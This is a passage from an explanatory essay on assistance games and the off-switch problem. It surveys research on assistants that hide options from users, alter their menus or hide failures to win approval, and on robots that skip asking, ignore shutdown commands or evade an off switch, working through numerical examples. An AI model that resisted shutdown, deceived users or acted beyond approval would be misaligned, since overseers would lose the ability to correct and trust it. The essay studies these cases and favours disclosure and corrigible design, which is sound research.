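4 × exp(4) / (exp(4) + 1) ≈ 3.93.

After reading the manual, she picks the better flag 99.9% of the time when it's worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it's worth 1. Her expected reward is

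0.5 × 7 × exp(7) / (exp(7) + 1) + 0.5 × exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) ≈ 3.86.

The assistant should therefore show her the summary. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because she doesn't reliably pick the option she thinks is best.

A less reliable user does better with the manual. With β = 0.5, she earns about 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary, and the two are equal when β is about 0.77. A user who makes many mistakes benefits from learning that a lot is at stake, because she then chooses more carefully. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, a sufficiently unreliable Boltzmann-rational human does at least as well with the extra information. A highly reliable one can do worse with it, but only if the information doesn't affect which option is best.

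The benefit of the summary is small in this example, never exceeding about 0.09 out of a possible 4 for any value of β, and it depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The user errs because she has learned that the choice hardly matters. A real person who read that one flag was slightly better would probably use it. Real people do get lost in long manuals, so summaries may help them more than they do in this calculation, but the example provides no evidence about this. Emmons and colleagues suggest testing other models of human decision-making and running studies with people.

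### How much to hide

Hiding things to communicate with the human can also destroy information that only she has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human then chooses from the rest, with Boltzmann errors. The assistant's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The researchers estimated the average reward from 30,000 trials.

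They first let the assistant see the second quality of two products and varied the human's rationality. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her no choice. As she became more rational, hiding many products became more costly. We can calculate the average reward exactly for the two extremes:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best she can see |
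|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With a perfectly reliable human, the assistant should hide only the least promising product, which raises the average reward by about 0.02.

The researchers then varied how much the assistant could see. When it saw nothing, each hidden product lowered the reward, in line with the theorem about private information. The more it saw, the more it should hide, but only up to a point. If it saw the second quality of all five products and the human always picked the best one visible, hiding two or three would earn about 1.42, compared with 1.33 for hiding none or four.

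In this game, the assistant can communicate only by hiding products. If it could tell the human the second quality of every product, she could add the two qualities and earn about 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little more than half of the possible gain from the assistant's knowledge.

A study with real people shows that narrowing someone's options can help without hiding anything. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 participants played a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of forest tiles, choosing one burning tile to put out at each step. An AI scored the burning tiles and let players choose only from those with scores close to the best. The others were faded but still visible. With the best setting, players earned about 30% more reward than people who could choose any burning tile, and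 about 2% more than the AI playing alone. As in the simulated shop, the best result came from limiting people's choices while still leaving them some.

This was a single toy game, and Straitouri and colleagues restricted players' actions without hiding anything from them. Players could see from a faded tile both that it was burning and that the AI had ruled it out. A list of CUDA versions with the incompatible ones greyed out would likewise give the user more information than either the full list or the filtered one.

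### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give the human false beliefs. They prove that if she knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. She does this by treating the assistant as part of her environment and applying Bayes' rule to what she sees. Interference may leave her more uncertain, but it doesn't make her beliefs systematically wrong. If the assistant's policy changes between games, she also needs to know the rule by which it changes.

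Suppose that each CUDA version is available with probability 0.8 and, independently, compatible with probability 0.5. The filtered list includes only versions that are both, so a version is missing with probability 0.6. The probability that it's available but incompatible is 0.4. If version 12 is missing, a user who knows how the list is filtered will put the probability that it's available at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, while a user who thinks the list shows every available version will be certain that it's unavailable.

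She doesn't have to be sure of the policy, as long as her uncertainty is calibrated. If half of all assistants filter their lists, she should give version 12 a 50% chance of being available. But few users of a commercial assistant could estimate such figures or describe how its developer updates it.

A user who doesn't know the policy may still do well in the game the assistant is solving. In the version-list example, she picks a version that works even though she believes the others don't exist. But that belief can hurt her elsewhere. Suppose she wants version 12 for a second computer, where it would work. Without the list, she would have given it an 80% chance of being available and tried to download it. After seeing the filtered list, she doesn't try. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can make people worse off if they take signals at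 face value.

An assistant that accounted for the second computer would have a reason to show the full list. The proofs assume that the shared reward covers everything the human cares about and that the assistant's model of the game includes everything she will do with what she learns. A real assistant's model would leave things out, and the human would be less likely to notice the gaps in the model if she couldn't see what the assistant had removed.

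She also can't easily tell helpful interference from harmful interference. An assistant that has learned to hide failures to win approval may leave the same short log as one that has removed irrelevant warnings. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. A note saying "four incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would keep most of the convenience of the short list and correct the user's mistake about version 12.

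### Preferences learned from an altered menu

Altering the menu also affects what an AI can learn from the human's choice. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they considered both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

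When an assistant hides an option, anyone who later reads a record of the choice without knowing this can misjudge what the user prefers. Suppose an assistant hides version 12 of a program and shows only version 11, which the user installs. We can't tell from her choice which version she prefers, because she would have installed version 11 either way. But a learner that assumes she saw both would count each such choice as evidence that she prefers version 11.

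Freedman and colleagues note that a robot can easily detect its mistake if the person picks something it assumed was impossible. Filtering the person's options never exposes the mistake this way, because everything on the filtered list is also on the full one. In their simulations, the median loss from wrong assumptions about the options was zero. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and the best option was missing from the person's set. The loss could then be ten times the largest loss when only one of these conditions held.

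An assistant that made the change itself can avoid this error, because it knows what it showed. In the cluster example, it should interpret the user's choice as one between a GPU node and a CPU node. If it used the real menu instead, it might conclude that she prefers AMD to Intel, when she picked the AMD node only because it was labelled as a GPU node. Developers who train a later model on records of such choices would need to store the menu each user saw.

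The inference also depends on what she believes about the menu. If she knows that the assistant sometimes invents a GPU node, she should still pick the kind she wants in case the menu is real, so her choice remains good evidence. If she knows that every such menu is false, she has no reason to favour either label, and the assistant learns nothing from her choice. The assistant can therefore learn her preferences from a false menu only while she thinks it might be true, which is hard to maintain if it tells her each time it has altered what she sees.

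## When an assistant with private information defers to the human

An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have a reason to act without asking her, just as it may have a reason to filter what she sees. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a human stop it. The game is a simple model of a broader worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off.

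### The original game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

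Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the robot in the bad case. In general, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)),

which here is the smaller of 8 and 2. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As with Good's theorem about free information, the robot can't expect to lose by waiting, since the human's decision reveals whether U is positive.

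The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.2, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it simply acted. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also find that making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful.

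In this game, the robot has no information that the human lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the two may have different information about the world, but they focus on a robot that lacks a fact the human knows.

### When each side knows half of what matters

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe a special case of a partially observable assistance game (POAG) in which each side can see something the other doesn't. The human and the assistant each receive an observation about the state of the world, S. The assistant then acts, switches itself off or waits, and if it waits, the human approves or refuses the action. Both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't. The payoff for acting is the same whether or not the assistant waits for approval first.

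In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant can see which. Legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
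|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. An assistant that never asked would average 1/2 by running legacy code and discarding modern code. If the human and the assistant could pool what they know, they would average 2.

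In the original game, the robot learns from a refusal that the action is bad. In the file-deletion game, the assistant learns only that the human has version 1.0. Having version 1.0 is a good reason not to run modern code, but legacy code works only on that version. If the assistant asked about legacy code, the human would refuse when it would work and approve when it would fail, for an average payoff of −1/2 instead of 1. She is perfectly rational, but she has to give the same answer for both kinds of code because she can't tell them apart.

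The assistant's decision to ask also gives the human information, but only because the assistant doesn't always ask. A human who knows its policy can infer from the question that the code is modern, and then answer correctly every time. Garber and colleagues describe waiting for the human's answer as implicit communication.

### When one side can make the decision

The conflict disappears if either side knows everything relevant that the other knows. If the human, who sees her version, could also see the code, the assistant could always wait and the pair would earn 2. If the assistant could also see the version, it would never need to wait, and the pair would still earn 2.

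Garber and colleagues call one side's observation redundant if it gives no information about the state of the world beyond what the other side has seen. They prove that if the assistant's observation is redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait, and if the human's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the full state, such as when both are unaware that the disk is about to fail.

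Letting the two sides send messages without penalty can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the human "this is legacy code", she has all the relevant facts and can make every decision. If she can instead tell the assistant which software version she has, it can decide alone. In general, a side that can report everything it saw can leave the decision to the other.

Better information also never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies, since the human and the assistant could always ignore the extra information. For this result, Garber and colleagues call one arrangement less informative than another if it adds noise to each side's observations separately. A shared random signal may determine which noise to add.

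Combining the two observations can raise the payoff even if the human and the assistant then know less in total. Suppose each sees one of two coin flips, and acting is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Their best pair of policies earns 3/4 on average. If the human instead learns only whether the coins match, and the assistant learns nothing, they can earn 1 on average, because the human knows whether to act.

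### How better information can reduce deference

It would be natural to expect an assistant to defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the computer has one of three versions and the code is one of two types, with all six combinations equally likely:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
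| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human first sees only whether the version number begins with 1 or 2. She refuses if it begins with 1, where running the code has an average payoff of −3/4, and approves if it begins with 2. The assistant does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If she sees the full number, she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. Her answers are always right for type B, but wrong for type A on 1.0 and 1.1. The assistant therefore asks about type B and runs type A without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3. Always asking would raise it only to 7/6.

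Giving the assistant less information can also make it ask less. In another example, an assistant can try to fix every bug in a program, but this may add new ones. The human knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. All six cases are again equally likely.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

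An assistant that sees all three levels should ask when there are few or some bugs and go ahead when there are many. When asked, a novice approves and an expert refuses, so every decision is right and the payoff is 11/6. Now suppose the assistant can't tell "some" from "many". Going ahead earns 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 over the four cases with some or many bugs, while asking earns 3 + 4 = 7. The assistant therefore asks only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3.

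A channel for messages can reduce deference too, if it is too narrow to carry everything the assistant knows. In the example that Garber and colleagues give, a pair that always asks does just as well as the pair that asks less, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie. Here is a simplified version with that change, in which the human knows the machine, the assistant knows the type of code, and all twelve cases are equally likely:

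| Machine | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the assistant should always ask. The human approves only on machine 4, for an average of 30/12 = 2.5. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it should use them to distinguish type 1 from type 2, so that the human can also approve type 1 on machine 1 and type 2 on machine 2. It should then run type 3 without asking, which raises the average to about 3.29. If it also asked about type 3, it would have to use the same message for two types, and the average would be 3.25. With a third message, the assistant could always ask, and the average would be about 3.46.

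In these games, new information lets the human and the assistant act in combinations of cases that they couldn't single out before. The best new combination may require the assistant to ask the human more often or less often. Garber and colleagues built the examples to prove that both can happen, and leave open how often either happens in practice.

### What the optimal pair takes for granted

The assistant in the file-deletion game asks about modern code partly because asking carries no penalty. On modern code it earns 2.5 on average with an answer and 0 without one, so it would stop asking if each question lowered its payoff by more than 2.5. In the first example, waiting raised the robot's payoff from 6 to 8, so a penalty of 2 would cancel the gain from waiting.

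When decisions repeat, a robot may also have a reason to ignore a shutdown command. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a robot with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, so it stays on and proposes the second action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave suggest giving the human a third answer, "don't do that, but stay on". She can then reserve the shutdown command for when no available action is worth taking.

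Over many rounds, the human may also have to judge long plans, which makes mistakes more likely. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then the questions become a burden. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks, before picking up each mug, whether it should shut off. An efficient robot would skip some of these questions, though it might still obey an explicit order to stop.

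The human also has to know the assistant's policy, or at least not be wrong about it. In the file-deletion game, she gives the right answers even if she infers nothing from the assistant's choice to ask. But if she wrongly believed that it asks only about legacy code, she would approve on version 1.0, where the modern code crashes her computer, and refuse on version 2.0, where it would work. The average payoff would fall from 7/4 to −3/4.

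If the human draws no conclusion from being asked, giving her more information can make both sides worse off. In a game described by Garber and colleagues, the human at first can't tell a safe case from a risky one, and approves both. The assistant switches itself off when it sees that the risky case would turn out badly, and they earn 1/2. Once she can tell the cases apart, she refuses the risky one even when the assistant knows it would turn out well. They then earn only 1/3.

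### When the assistant may be wrong about the payoff

In all these games, the assistant maximises the human's payoff, so when it chooses not to ask, that is by definition good for her. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. The assistant may also have learned the wrong payoffs.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that legacy code on version 2.0 does serious damage, so that running it is worth −L instead of −1. The human knows about the danger, but the assistant's model leaves it out. If the code is this dangerous and the assistant always asks, she refuses everything and they earn 0. Always asking lowers their average earnings by 3/4 when the assistant's table is right, but it is the better policy overall if L is above 305.

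An assistant that knew about the 1% chance would include it in its calculation and ask when L was large enough. The danger comes from errors that its uncertainty doesn't cover. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which outweighs the gains from all the other cases.

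Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by carrying on. If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down whenever it ignores her, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot may find a way to avoid the switch. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, carefully checked part of the program rather than on the whole reward model being correct.

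More learning doesn't necessarily solve this. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an AI might avoid shutdown, learn all it can about people's values, and then act without deferring to them. That could be fine if it learned the right values, but if it didn't, it might never discover the mistake, as with the umbrella carriers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

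One response is to make deference a separate goal that always comes before the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the assistant five scores, in order of priority: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that this assistant always waits in a version of the partially observable game, whatever each side can see and even if the human makes mistakes.

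In the file-deletion game without messages, an assistant that always waits for the human would earn the pair 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's version allows messages, so the assistant could truthfully say which code it has and still wait for the human to decide. They would then earn 2. Strict deference therefore lowers their payoff in this game, by 3/4, only if the assistant can't explain what it knows.

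Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't guarantee a good result, since a human can approve harmful actions. A payoff of at least 0 is guaranteed only if she stops the assistant whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutting down, and if shutting down is not itself harmful on average. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can do better than one that obeys blindly. However, a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should. Irrelevant extra features make it obey more than it should, so Milli and colleagues recommend a more complex model if designers want robots to err towards obedience.

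Other recent work also tries to make oversight depend less on learning the right preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI accepts changes to it, since the original off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the human. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without asking the AI to infer what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats a human override as a penalty that doesn't depend on the AI's goal.
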